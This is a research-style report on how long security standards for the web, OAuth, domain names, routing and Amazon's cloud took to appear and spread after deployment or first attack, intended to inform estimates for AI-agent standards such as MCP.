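# How long past technologies took to get security standards after attacks began, and what this suggests for AI agents

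## The four technologies and how to measure a lag

New computing technologies tend to reach the public before anyone has agreed how to secure them. The web, cloud computing, mobile phones and industrial control systems each came into use without at least one of three things: common rules for access, a shared way to number security flaws, or a security profession organised around the technology. AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that use tools to take actions toward a goal, are spreading now. The four earlier technologies are a natural basis for estimating how long security standards for agents will take. The estimate needs two dates for each technology, when the wait for standards began and when it ended. Choosing each date requires a rule, because reasonable people can pick dates years apart.

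The web is a system of linked documents and programs that anyone with a browser can request from servers over the internet. A web server has to accept input from strangers, and a program that handles this input carelessly can let them run commands on the server.

Cloud computing is the rental of storage and processing power over the internet. A customer may run its whole business from one online control panel, so anyone who gets into the panel controls the business. Attackers can also rent machines as easily as anyone else.

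Modern mobile phones are pocket computers that run apps from outside developers. These apps share the device with the user's messages, contacts and location data, so the phone's maker has to decide what each app is allowed to access.

Industrial control systems (ICS) are the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and power grids. Engineers designed many of them for closed plant networks, where anyone who could send a command was presumably on staff. Once operators linked plants to radio and outside networks, outsiders could move machinery by sending false commands.

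### What has to arrive

Access rules cover two checks. Authentication is checking who or what is making a request, and authorization is deciding what that person or program may do. For example, a bank's website authenticates a customer by password, then authorizes that customer to see only their own account.

Either check can fail on its own. *Code Spaces Destroyed by Cyber Attack* (Goldman, 2014) reported that in June 2014 an intruder got into the Amazon control panel of Code Spaces, a company that stored other firms' code, and was able to act as the owner. The company shut down for good. The clothing retailer Guess had a problem with authorization. In *In the Matter of Guess?, Inc* (2003), the FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, alleged that any visitor could read every table in the shop's database, including card numbers, by typing certain characters into a browser's address bar.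 This technique is called SQL injection, after the language in which programs query databases.

"Standard" is a looser term. In *From TCP/IP to MCP*, a comparison of internet protocols with those for AI agents, Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) point out that protocols often become standards simply because people adopt them. They distinguish formal bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, industry-led consortia such as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and single companies promoting their own specifications. Here, a standard means a published specification that organisations other than its originator can implement, dated from its first publication. Where a company wrote the specification and a wider body later took it over, both dates are given. Netscape was developing its web encryption protocol around 1996, and the IETF, which had taken the protocol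 over, published its version in 1999. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most widely used way to connect AI agents to outside tools, in November 2024 and passed it to an industry foundation in December 2025.

A flaw-tracking process is a continuing public list that gives each known flaw one identifier, under stated rules about who may assign it. A series of warnings does not meet this definition. In March 1996, Australia's computer emergency response team issued warning AA-96.01 about phf, a small program that came with popular web server software. CERT/CC (1996), its American counterpart at Carnegie Mellon University, reprinted the warning and years later filed the same flaw under its own number, VU#20276. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE) exists so that everyone can use one number for such a flaw.

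A professional body is an organisation through which practitioners in a field agree on guidance, train one another or certify one another. One company's security staff do not qualify, and neither does a mailing-list thread where network operators exchange information. We date a body from the day it starts work, which can be well after it is announced.

### Two lags and a worked example

A lag can be measured from first deployment or from first attack. Publication lag is the time from that start date to the first published standard or, for flaw tracking and professional bodies, to the first working institution. Adoption lag is the time from the same start date until most systems in use follow the standard.

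Suppose a company starts selling an internet-connected door lock in January 2010. Burglars first open one remotely in January 2014, and an industry group publishes a security standard for such locks in January 2016. The publication lag is six years from deployment and two years from the first attack.

Now suppose that owners have ten million locks in service when the standard appears, that they replace a million old ones each year, and that every new lock follows the standard from then on. Half the locks comply by January 2021, and a majority very soon after. The adoption lag is then about 11 years from deployment and about seven from the first attack. Five of those years are spent replacing half of the installed base, the equipment already in place. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that every manufacturer complies at once.

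### The start dates

In the dates below, deployment means the first day outsiders could get the earliest product, service or protocol of its type that is still in general use. First attack means the earliest dated record of someone using or attacking the technology to affect other people's systems without permission. Published descriptions of a possible attack do not count.

| Technology | Deployment | First attack | Years between |
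|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 6 August 1991: public announcement, with software to download | 14 March 1996: warning that attackers were exploiting phf | 4.6 |
| Cloud computing | 14 March 2006: Amazon S3 (storage) opens | 1 July 2008: report of spam and viruses coming from Amazon EC2 (rented computers) | 2.3 |
| Mobile phones | 29 June 2007: iPhone goes on sale | 2004: Cabir worm, on an earlier generation of phones | about −3 |
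| Industrial control systems | 1979: Modbus protocol | 2000: attack on the Maroochy sewage system, Australia | about 21 |

The web's first date is that of *WorldWideWeb*, a newsgroup message by its inventor, Berners-Lee (1991). The cloud dates come from Amazon's press release *S3 Provides Application Programming Interface for Highly Scalable Reliable, Low-Latency Storage* (2006) and from *Amazon EC2’s spam and malware problems* (2008), a jmason.ie blog post that quotes a *Washington Post* report from the day before. The iPhone's date is the one Apple (2007) announced. The dates for Cabir, Modbus and Maroochy are the conventional ones and are accurate only to the year.

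Cabir, the worm in the phone row, appeared before the iPhone existed and ran on a type of phone that has since disappeared. It did little except copy itself from phone to phone over Bluetooth. It therefore doesn't show how long iPhone and Android owners waited for protection, and their lag is better measured from when those phones were deployed.

### How the start date changes the answer

If D is the date of deployment, A the date of the first attack and S the date a standard was published, then the lag from deployment is S − D and the lag from first attack is S − A. The two measures differ by A − D, whenever the standard was published. The last column of the table gives this difference in years. For example, a control-system standard published in 2005 would have come 26 years after deployment and five years after the first attack. One critic could call that a scandal and another could call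 it fairly prompt, even though they agreed on the facts.

The web's deployment can also be dated in more than one way. According to CERN's *A short history of the Web*, CERN, the physics laboratory where Berners-Lee worked, gave its own staff the web software in March 1991, five months before outsiders could have it. Berners-Lee described the browser he released that August as a "very alpha test" prototype. CERN made the code royalty-free in April 1993, but late that year there were still only about 500 known web servers. By the end of 1994 there were 10,000, with 10 million users. Measuring from mass use in late 1994, rather than from the 1991 release, shortens every web lag by more than three years.

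Amazon's cloud has at least four possible start dates. Its storage service launched in March 2006, and AWS, Amazon's cloud division, announced a test version of its computer-rental service, EC2, that August (AWS, 2006). AWS opened the test to all developers in October 2007, according to its *Amazon EC2* (2007). Dr. Dobb's reported that EC2 left testing and gained a service guarantee more than two years after its launch. People had already complained of spam from EC2 by then, so using this last date would put the first attack before deployment. For phones, choosing Android over the iPhone moves the start 16 months later, to 22 October 2008, when the first Android phone went on sale, according to T‑Mobile's *T‑Mobile Launches the Highly Anticipated T‑Mobile G1* (2008). Its app store opened the same day, according to Android Developers Blog's *Android Market* (2008), so Android owners could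 install strangers' software from the outset.

Nobody can adjust the earliest public date to suit a conclusion, but starting from it includes years in which hardly anyone was at risk. Amazon's storage service began with about 400 storage nodes in 15 racks and now holds more than 500 trillion objects (AWS, *Twenty years of Amazon S3 and building what's next*, 2026). Technologies also grow at different rates. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of over 70,000 potential MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents) about 15 months after that protocol's release, and they say the internet took roughly two decades to reach a comparable number of host computers. The amount of exposure in a year without a standard can therefore vary widely.

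The first attack must also concern the same weakness as the standard. Web encryption protects data travelling between browser and server. It would not have protected the servers that attackers entered through phf, and it did not protect Guess, whose website assured customers that all orders travelled over encrypted connections. The phf attacks are therefore a poor starting point for measuring the wait for web encryption.

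### Demonstrations and attacks that did harm

Researchers often publish an attack before criminals use it, and the two dates can differ by years. On the web, the order varied. Attackers were already using the phf flaw when the Australian team sent out its warning, and CERT/CC's *phf CGI Script fails to guard against newline characters* (2001) describes wide exploitation through 1996 and 1997. The public record of SQL injection begins with a description of the attack in rain.forest.puppy's *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (1998), an article in the hacker magazine *Phrack* dated 25 December 1998. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a trusted website to pass malicious code to a visitor's browser, received a formal warning in February 2000. CERT/CC had received no reports of malicious use at that point, according to its *Malicious HTML Tags Embedded in Client Web Requests* (2000).

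The Guess case falls in between. The FTC dated the reading of card numbers to February 2002 and referred only to "a visitor". Netcraft's *US Regulators Probe Security Lapses at Retailers* said that a programmer, Jeremiah Jacks, found the hole and exposed card data at Guess and later at the pet-supplies chain PetCo. Real customers' data left the database without permission, but the person responsible was showing that it could happen. The table's rule would count this as an attack because it reached someone else's live system. A reader who wants to count only criminal harm would leave it out.

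For the cloud, the dispute is over who was harmed. On 22 June 2008 Paul Kelly of the firm Blacknight counted about 4 million login attempts in one day from EC2 addresses against 20 machines on his network. His message, which Eubanks (2008) quoted to fellow network operators in *Intrustion attempts from Amazon EC2 IPs*, did not mention a successful break-in. The following week's spam did reach people, and an Amazon spokesperson confirmed that the company had acted against the machines responsible.

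In December 2009 researchers found a control centre for Zeus, a network of hijacked computers, running on Amazon's EC2 cloud. *Hackers find a home in Amazon's EC2 cloud* (McMillan, 2009) reports that one of them called it the first use of that cloud for this type of crime. Press reports said the criminals got in through a customer's hacked website, which would make that customer a victim too, but Amazon replied in *Zeus Botnet Controller* (AWS, 2009) that it had found no evidence of this. In 2014 an attack clearly did ruin a cloud customer, Code Spaces. The first attack therefore dates to 2008 if renting the cloud to attack others counts, but may date to as late as 2014 if the victim must be a customer. A date based on attacks against customers is better suited to questions about access control, because access rules protect customers' accounts but do little about a paying customer who sends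 spam.

To measure how institutions respond to damage, it is better to count the lag from the first recorded harm than from the first published demonstration of an attack. The date of a demonstration depends on how many researchers are looking and how freely they publish, so a technology with an active research community would appear to have waited longer for its standards merely because the count started sooner. Demonstrations still matter because a weakness exists whether or not anyone has published a way to exploit it. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) makes this point about papers that describe attacks. Recorded dates of harm can be too late, since victims may not notice an attack or may keep quiet about it, so a lag counted from the first recorded harm is a minimum.

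### Lags that have not ended, and lags below zero

Some waits for adoption are still going on. The IETF's security extensions for the domain name system, the internet's address directory, date from 2005, and Bucknall and colleagues put their adoption in 2026 at under 10%. That wait has lasted 21 years, even counting only from publication. Version 6 of the Internet Protocol has been a standard since 1998 but serves only around half of internet users. Other waits never end because a competing standard is adopted instead. In the 1980s, European governments, IBM and other large vendors backed the Open Systems Interconnection model over the internet's protocols, but it disappeared as a working set of protocols.

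Statisticians call a lag that hasn't ended yet "right-censored", and leaving such cases out makes past lags look shorter than they were. In an invented example with four lags, one lasted four years, one lasted six, and two are still open after 15 and 20 years. The average of the finished lags is five years. Treating the open ones as if they ended today raises the average to 11.25 years, which is still too low because both will run longer. A safer summary gives the share of cases still waiting at each age. In this example, three in four were still waiting after four years, and half were still waiting after six years and at 15. The distortion is greatest for young technologies. MCP came out in November 2024, so by December 2026 no finished lag counted from its release can exceed 25 months, and a table of only finished lags would show short ones however long the open ones eventually last.

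A lag is negative when the standard or safeguard comes before the start date. According to the FTC's complaint, at least one security organisation released free protective measures against attacks on web applications in 1998, and the industry began to receive reports of successful attacks in 2000, which gives a lag of minus two years. But phf was also a web program, and attackers were exploiting it in 1996. Measured from 1996, the same safeguards came two years late.

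Negative lags should stay negative in the data, because rounding them up to zero hides the cases in which someone prepared in time. They show only when protective measures were published, not when websites adopted them. According to the FTC, the Guess website was vulnerable to SQL injection from at least October 2000, two years after the free measures were published, and was still vulnerable in February 2002.

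## Encryption and delegated access on the web

The early web had no standard for encryption, which stops strangers on the network from reading or changing what passes between a browser and a website. It also had no standard for delegated access, which lets one site use a person's account at another without knowing the password. Netscape, an early browser maker, published an encryption standard within four years of the web's release, but most browsing was unencrypted until about 2017. The standard for delegated access, OAuth, came out in 2007, and its designers have been repairing it since.

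### SSL, TLS and HTTPS

Browsers and web servers exchange pages through the Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP). The IETF published version 1.0, which had no encryption, in May 1996 as RFC 1945. RFC 1945 describes how a browser can send a username and password, and warns that both cross the network as readable text. Anyone who controlled a point on the route, such as the owner of a café's wireless network, could copy a password or alter a page before it arrived.

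Netscape encrypted web connections so that people could enter card numbers in online shops. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) dates the first of these connections to about 1994. Netscape published the specification for version 2.0 of its protocol, the Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), in February 1995. The IETF then took over SSL, renamed it Transport Layer Security (TLS), and published TLS 1.0 as RFC 2246 in January 1999. RFC 2818, published in May 2000, explains how to run HTTP over TLS, a combination called HTTPS.

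An HTTPS connection starts when the server sends the browser a certificate, a signed statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular domain name. The signature comes from a certificate authority, an organisation that browser makers trust. The browser checks the signature, the name and the expiry date, and the server proves that it holds the matching private key. The browser and server then agree on a fresh secret and use it to encrypt everything they send. An eavesdropper can still see roughly how much data passes and often which site the browser is visiting, but not the content. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues) notes that cross-site scripting still works against HTTPS sites.

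The SSL protocol itself had flaws, and Netscape replaced version 2.0 with a redesigned version 3.0 in 1996. In 2014 Google researchers published POODLE, an attack that recovers pieces of the data sent over an SSL 3.0 connection, and in 2015 the IETF told everyone to stop using SSL 3.0. The IETF retired TLS 1.0 in March 2021, 22 years after publishing it. Aas and colleagues considered these flaws less dangerous than the number of sites with no encryption. As late as 2015, between 55% and 70% of page loads used plain HTTP.

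### Why most sites went without encryption

For years, sites used HTTPS mainly for payments, where card-industry rules required it. In February 2017, almost 17 years after the IETF published HTTPS, Felt and colleagues found that 44% of 100 popular sites outside Google sent visitors to HTTPS by default. Of nearly a million sites on a broader list, 40% could serve pages over HTTPS but only 10% did so by default.

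Certificates were a large part of the problem. In 2015 the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year to cover one domain name, and $766 to cover all its subdomains too. The site's administrator had to choose a product, generate a key, prove control of the domain, pay, wait (sometimes for days) and then configure the server. Installation alone often took more than an hour, and the administrator had to repeat the whole process when the certificate expired. Aas and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which only 45% of certificates on HTTPS servers were correctly configured. About 13% were so badly configured that some visitors could not reach the site. Before free automated certificates existed, administrators let about one in five trusted certificates expire before renewing them.

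A site owner who skipped all this usually lost nothing. Visitors bore the risk of eavesdropping, and few could tell when it happened. Bucknall and colleagues therefore describe the obstacles as practical and economic, because the technology had been ready since the late 1990s.

### Free certificates, browser warnings and a federal deadline

Let's Encrypt is a non-profit certificate authority that issues certificates automatically and for free. It grew out of two projects that merged in May 2013, one at the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the other at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. It opened to the public on 3 December 2015.

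A program on a bakery's web server asks Let's Encrypt for a certificate for the bakery's domain name. Let's Encrypt replies with a challenge, most often to put a particular value at a set location on the website, and then checks that location. Only someone in control of the site should be able to put the value there, so Let's Encrypt treats a match as proof of control and signs the certificate. The program installs the certificate and repeats the process before it expires after 90 days. Let's Encrypt deliberately keeps the lifetime short to encourage automation, since few people would want to renew by hand every quarter. The IETF published the procedure as a standard, ACME, in 2019.

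By January 2019, Let's Encrypt had issued more than 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names. By the end of 2025, it was serving more than 700 million websites (Aas, 2025, *A Note from our Executive Director*).

It is hard to say how much of the rise in HTTPS was due to Let's Encrypt. Aas and colleagues, who include its founders, credit it with significant growth. Felt and colleagues attribute growth among smaller sites to Let's Encrypt and to publishing platforms, such as Squarespace, that began to support HTTPS. They attribute growth among top sites to public demand and to new browser features that work only over HTTPS. That division is plausible, since paying $178 a year for a certificate would not have deterred a large company. Richard Barnes co-wrote both papers, so they are not fully independent.

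In early 2017, Firefox and Chrome began warning people about typing passwords and card numbers into HTTP pages. Chrome began labelling every HTTP page "Not Secure" in July 2018. Most desktop browsing already used HTTPS by February 2017, so the warnings cannot explain the first half of the rise in HTTPS use, though they may well have contributed to the second half.

Browser makers also had to wait for more sites to adopt encryption before they could warn more forcefully, because people learn to ignore a warning that appears on every other page. Chrome introduced its strongest measure only in October 2026. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) announced that the browser now asks every user for permission before it makes an insecure connection. The old label appeared only after the browser had sent the user's data. Google could turn the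 prompt on for everyone because so few sites would trigger it. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that nearly 95% of desktop users see no such prompt in a given week.

On 8 June 2015, the US government's chief information officer signed a memorandum ordering all public federal websites to move to HTTPS by 31 December 2016, as *HTTPS Everywhere for Government* (Scott, 2015) announced. 18F (2017), a government technology office, tracked about 1,000 main federal domains over the 18 months after the memorandum. The share of federal domains with HSTS, a setting that tells browsers to use only HTTPS for a site, rose from 2% to 43%. A scan of the million most popular sites in October 2016 found HSTS on about 3%.

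This is the best evidence for any of the three causes, because the wider web serves as a rough comparison group. Federal sites started at about the level the wider web was still at in late 2016, and their numbers jumped in the last month before the deadline. 18F belonged to the agency helping departments comply, so it had an interest in the result, but it published its data. The order covered so few sites that its direct effect on the web as a whole must have been small.

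### How much of the web is encrypted now

The measured share of web browsing that uses HTTPS depends on what one counts. Felt and colleagues give the example of two people who read the same nine unencrypted pages from one encrypted search page. The first opens each result in a new tab, so the browser counts one encrypted load and nine unencrypted ones, or 10% HTTPS. The second uses the Back button to return to the search page between results, reloading it each time, so the browser counts about 50% HTTPS.

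The makers of Chrome and Firefox have published long-running counts of HTTPS use. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) gives Chrome's, and *The State of https Adoption on the Web* (Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues) gives Firefox's. Ranges in the table show variation across operating systems.

| Date | What was counted | Share over HTTPS | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Firefox page loads | under 30% | Kerschbaumer and colleagues |
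| 2015 | Chrome page loads | 30–45% | Thompson and colleagues |
| January 2017 | Chrome page requests | 45% on Android, 53% on Windows | 18F |
| 2019 | Chrome page loads | 72–95% | Aas and colleagues |
| About 2020 | Chrome page loads | 95–99% | Thompson and colleagues |
| Early 2025 | Firefox page loads, improved count | about 92% | Kerschbaumer and colleagues |
| October 2025 | Chrome page loads, public sites only | 97% on Linux to over 99% on Android and Mac | Thompson and colleagues |

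HTTPS use has barely grown since about 2020. Let's Encrypt (2025) puts it at around 80% worldwide, using Firefox's older series, but Kerschbaumer and colleagues explain that this series undercounts HTTPS. Their improved count covers more than 140 million Firefox users over four weeks in January and February 2025. Of all page loads, 90.4% began as HTTPS and various mechanisms upgraded another 1.7%. A further 5.5% went to local network addresses, such as a home router's settings page, for which trusted certificates are hard to get. Only the remaining 2.4% were ordinary web pages sent unencrypted.

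HTTPS use has varied widely between countries. In early 2017 the typical Firefox user in Japan loaded 37% of pages over HTTPS, and in South Korea 33%. By 2025 the national shares were 93.8% and 91.2%. The 2017 and 2025 measures differ slightly, but not enough to explain the increase. In Sudan and Myanmar, only a little over half of page loads used HTTPS in 2025.

### Handing over the password

Encryption protects a password on its way to a website, but it doesn't protect a user who gives the password to the wrong site. From 1999, companies such as Yodlee showed customers all their bank balances on one page by logging in to each bank with the customer's password. By the mid-2000s, many social networks were asking new members for their email passwords to search their address books for friends.

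RFC 6749, the IETF's specification of OAuth 2.0, lists what is wrong with this:

- The outside site has to store the password in a form it can read back, so a break-in there exposes the user's account everywhere the password works.
- The password opens the whole account. A site that needs only the address book can also read the mail, send messages and perhaps lock out the owner.
- The user can't cut off one outside site without changing the password, which cuts off all the others too.

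It also taught people the bad habit of entering a password on any page that requested one, as phishing pages do.

Flickr, Google and Yahoo each built a different alternative that gave outside programs limited access, so developers had to write new code for each one. A small group of developers from several web companies combined the common practices into one open specification and published it as OAuth Core 1.0 in December 2007.

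### An OAuth exchange, step by step

OAuth 2.0, the version in general use today, offers several ways to grant access. The main one is the authorization-code exchange. Suppose Dana keeps her running log on a service called Trackbook and wants to let a coaching site, Pacer, read it. Pacer has already registered with Trackbook, which gave it a public identifier and a secret and recorded the Pacer web address users should return to.

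1. Dana clicks "Connect Trackbook" on Pacer. Pacer creates a random value, remembers that it belongs to Dana's session, and sends her browser to Trackbook. The request carries Pacer's identifier, the return address, the random value and the permission Pacer wants, "read workouts".
2. Trackbook asks Dana to log in on its own page. Pacer never sees her password. Trackbook then shows her who is asking and for what, and she approves.
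3. Trackbook sends her browser back to Pacer's return address with two things attached: the random value and a one-time code that expires within minutes.
4. Pacer checks that the random value is the one it gave to Dana. If it isn't, someone may be trying to slip another person's code into her session, and Pacer stops.
5. Pacer's server contacts Trackbook's server directly and presents the code together with its own secret. Trackbook checks that it issued this code to Pacer, that the code is still valid and that nobody has used it before. It replies with an access token, a long string of characters that stands for Dana's permission.
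6. Pacer sends the token with each request for workouts. If Pacer tries to delete a workout, Trackbook refuses, because the token covers only reading. Dana can cancel the token at Trackbook whenever she likes without changing her password.

Trackbook sends a code in step 3 instead of the token because whatever passes through the browser can end up in its history or in a server's logs. A thief could use a stolen token directly but could do little with a stolen code without also having Pacer's secret. Apps that can't store a secret securely need an extension called PKCE as an extra safeguard.

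In the terms used earlier, Trackbook authenticates Dana in step 2 and authorizes Pacer in steps 5 and 6.

### The flaws in OAuth

In April 2009, 16 months after the first version appeared, OAuth's designers announced a serious flaw in it. Unlike the exchange above, OAuth 1.0 began with the outside site collecting a temporary token, which the user then approved. An attacker could start the process at Pacer from his own account, stop before approving anything, and send the approval link to Dana. The link led to the real Trackbook and named the real Pacer, so Dana would have no reason to be suspicious. If she approved, the attacker could go back and finish the process, and Pacer would connect Dana's log to his account.

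This is a session-fixation attack, in which the attacker sets up a session and gets the victim to complete it. Even sites that followed the specification exactly were vulnerable, because the protocol did not check that the person who approved the request was the person who had started it. The designers published a repaired version, 1.0a, in June 2009. It gave the approving user a new code that the outside site had to present to get access. The IETF published the repaired protocol as RFC 5849 in April 2010.

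OAuth 2.0 followed in October 2012 as RFC 6749, a new design incompatible with version 1.0. The earlier version required the outside site to sign each request cryptographically, which developers found hard to get right. Version 2.0 generally drops the signatures and relies on TLS encryption to keep tokens from being stolen in transit. Its lead editor, Eran Hammer, resigned a few months before publication and took his name off the document, arguing among other things that it was less secure than version 1.0.

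In 2016 Daniel Fett, Ralf Küsters and Guido Schmitz of the University of Trier built a formal model of OAuth 2.0 and discovered the "mix-up" attack. The attacker confuses a site that accepts logins from several providers about which one it is dealing with, so the site sends a code from a legitimate provider to a malicious one. The IETF published a standard countermeasure, RFC 9207, in March 2022.

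In January 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published RFC 9700, its current security guidance for OAuth 2.0, which collects lessons from earlier attacks. Providers must now compare return addresses character by character, with a narrow exception for apps running on the user's own device, because looser matching had let attackers divert codes to their own pages. The guidance advises against an option in the 2012 standard that delivered tokens straight through the browser. It also bans an option in which the outside program collects the user's password and exchanges it for a token. The standard had permitted this for more than 12 years, although OAuth was created to stop outside programs from collecting passwords.

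OAuth 2.1 is meant to combine these corrections in a single document. The IETF's working group adopted it in 2020, and it was still a draft in late 2025. When MCP added OAuth in March 2025, its designers built on that draft.

### The lags for encryption and OAuth

The web's release on 6 August 1991 serves as the deployment date for both standards. In February 1994, CERT/CC warned that intruders were recording network traffic and had captured login details for tens of thousands of systems. This is the best candidate for a matching first attack for encryption. The logins were for remote-access and file-transfer services rather than websites, but the same technique works on unencrypted web pages.

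An early well-known case of shared-password abuse is Quechup, a social network that got into members' address books and in September 2007 sent invitations to everyone in them. Earlier abuse is likely, but such misuse tends to go unrecorded because a provider has little way of knowing who typed a correct password.

| Event | Years from the web's release | Years from first attack |
|---|---|---|
| Netscape publishes SSL 2.0, February 1995 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
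| IETF publishes HTTPS, May 2000 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
| HTTPS carries most desktop browsing, February 2017 | 25.5 | 23.0 |
| Developers publish OAuth 1.0, December 2007 | 16.3 | 0.2 |
| IETF publishes OAuth 1.0, April 2010 | 18.7 | 2.6 |
| Twitter stops accepting passwords from outside apps, August 2010 | 19.1 | 3.0 |
| Google does the same for most apps and personal accounts, May 2022 | 30.8 | 14.7 |

For encryption, the publication lag from deployment is 3.5 years using Netscape's publication date and 8.8 years using the IETF's. The adoption lag is 25.5 years, measured by page loads. It would be longer if measured by websites, since only 10% of sites on the million-site list used HTTPS by default in February 2017.

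OAuth's 16.3-year lag overstates the wait, because in 1991 nobody had online accounts to share. Measured from the password-collecting services of 1999, the publication lag is eight or nine years. The lag of 0.2 years from first attack is too short because records of earlier abuse are missing. OAuth's adoption lag is also less certain than that of HTTPS, because browser data can't show how many programs still log in with a user's password. Twitter stopped accepting passwords from outside apps less than three years after OAuth was published. Google took more than 14 years, but it had far more old mail and calendar programs to keep working.

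### Domain names and internet routing

Two other internet standards spread slowly after the IETF published them. One is DNSSEC, a set of domain-name extensions that lets a domain's owner sign its address records so that nobody can forge them. The IETF published the first version in January 1997. Its successor proved too cumbersome to run on a large scale, so the IETF published a rewrite in 2005. Nearly 30 years after the first version, adoption is still below 10%.

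Internet routing has a similar weakness. Networks use a protocol called BGP to announce which addresses they can reach, and BGP has no built-in way to check whether an announcement is true. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube within Pakistan and accidentally drew in YouTube traffic from around the world. In February 2012 the IETF published the framework for a remedy, the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), which lets the holder of a block of addresses sign a statement of which network may announce them. Bucknall and colleagues report that RPKI reached 50% coverage only recently, more than a decade after the framework was published.

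In both cases a signature protects people only if somebody else checks it. Domain owners gain little from adopting DNSSEC while most internet providers ignore the signatures, and providers gain little from checking signatures while most domains are unsigned. HTTPS had less of this problem because every major browser supported it by the late 1990s. A single website could protect its visitors as soon as its owner had a certificate.

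## Access control in cloud services and mobile apps

A cloud provider both issues and checks its customers' keys, so it can change the access rules for its whole service on its own. Makers of phone operating systems have similar control because apps must go through the operating system to reach a user's contacts or photos. Neither has to wait for a committee to agree, or for millions of other people to install certificates or check signatures. Amazon, Apple and Google released new controls quickly once they decided to act, but they sometimes took years to decide. They took even longer to change defaults that other people's programs relied on.

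### One key for the whole account

Each of Amazon's first cloud customers had a master key, which their programs used to sign requests. Anyone who held it could read or delete everything in the account and rent more machines at the customer's expense. Alestic's *Improving Security on EC2 With AWS Identity and Access Management (IAM)* (2010) explains that a customer who wanted a server to back up its own disk automatically had to store the master key on that server, so an intruder on one machine could take over the whole account.

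On 2 September 2010, AWS (2010) released a preview of Identity and Access Management (IAM), and it opened the service fully around May 2011. With IAM, the account owner creates a separate user, with its own key, for each person or program. AWS's *IAM* explains that a new user can do nothing until the owner attaches a policy, which is a short document listing what the user may do. This policy is enough for the backup program:

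```json
{
  "Version": "2008-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "ec2:CreateSnapshot",
    "Resource": "*"
  }]
}
```

The first line gives the version of the policy language. "Action" specifies the one permitted operation, copying a disk, and the asterisk extends that permission to every disk in the account. AWS denies anything that no policy allows. An intruder who stole this key could run up a bill for unwanted copies, but could not use it to read or delete the customer's data.

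The new keys worked in any program that accepted the old ones, so customers could switch without rewriting their software. They could also keep using the master key. IAM had been generally available for three years when an intruder took over the Code Spaces control panel in June 2014.

About 10% of Datadog's customers still had an active master key in 2022, according to the cloud monitoring company's *State of AWS Security* (2022). Some of the keys were 13 years old and so predated IAM.

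IAM users' keys don't expire by themselves either. In August 2011, AWS added a safer option that lets employees use their ordinary company login and receive credentials that expire (AWS, 2011). By 2026, 63% of organisations used only this kind of login for the AWS control panel, according to Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026). But the share of IAM users with a key more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. These figures come from companies that pay for monitoring, which are probably more careful than most, so the overall figures may be worse.

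### Public storage buckets

A bucket is a named container for files on S3, Amazon's storage service. New buckets have always been private, but the owner can open one to the public, for example to host the images on a website. Owners could do this with a policy like the one above or with an older mechanism called an access control list (ACL), which can also apply to a single file. Both were easy to get wrong. For example, an ACL that admitted "authenticated users" let in anyone with an AWS account, including people at other companies.

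The security firm Rapid7 (2018) says exposed cloud storage buckets first came to light in 2013, when it wrote about them. The problem may be older. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) says the first breaches involving public cloud storage happened more than 15 years before its publication, which would be 2010 or before, but doesn't name a case.

AWS introduced Block Public Access on 15 November 2018 (AWS, 2018). AWSInsider (2018) reported that its purpose was to curb a "rash of data leaks". AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access* describes its four settings. Two reject any new ACL or policy that would make files public, and the other two cancel the effect of existing public ACLs and policies. An administrator can turn on all four for a whole account, which prevents exceptions for individual buckets.

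From that day, AWS turned on all four switches for any bucket that a person created through its website. It left buckets created by scripts and other programs without the block for more than four years. AWS's *Heads-Up* announced the wider default in December 2022, and AWS (2023) confirmed on 28 April 2023 that the change had reached every region. A script that tries to make a new bucket public now gets an error unless it first removes the block. AWS probably delayed the change and gave four months' notice because it could break customers' scripts. The new default did not apply to existing buckets.

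By September 2024, the block covered 79% of buckets in the sample behind Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024), up from 73% a year earlier. The share of buckets that were public barely changed, from 1.5% to 1.48%. This suggests that the block was mostly spreading to buckets that would have stayed private anyway. Some buckets are public on purpose, so the 1.48% are not all mistakes. Tafani-Dereeper reports that coverage had begun to level off by 2025.

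### Capital One and the metadata service

A program on a server rented from Amazon often needs credentials, for example to read files from a storage bucket. The program can get temporary credentials from Amazon's metadata service, so the customer doesn't have to store a permanent key on the server. The service is at an address that only software on that server can reach, and the credentials carry whatever permissions the customer has given the server.

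The first version of the metadata service answered any ordinary web request from the server. This was dangerous if an outsider could choose what the server requested. Suppose a website shows a preview of any page whose address a visitor enters. If the visitor enters the metadata service's address, the server fetches its own credentials and displays them. This attack is called server-side request forgery (SSRF).

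Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019) explains how an intruder used this technique against the American bank Capital One. The bank ran a firewall on Amazon's cloud to filter requests to its web applications. A configuration mistake let an outsider send a request through the firewall to the metadata service, which returned the firewall's credentials. Capital One had given the firewall permission to list and read the files in its storage buckets, far more than a firewall needs.

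An intruder accessed Capital One's files on 22 and 23 March 2019. The bank disclosed the breach on 29 July, after a tip from an outside researcher (Capital One, 2019). The breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, and the bank expected it to cost $100 million to $150 million that year. The files were encrypted, but the intruder's access also allowed decryption.

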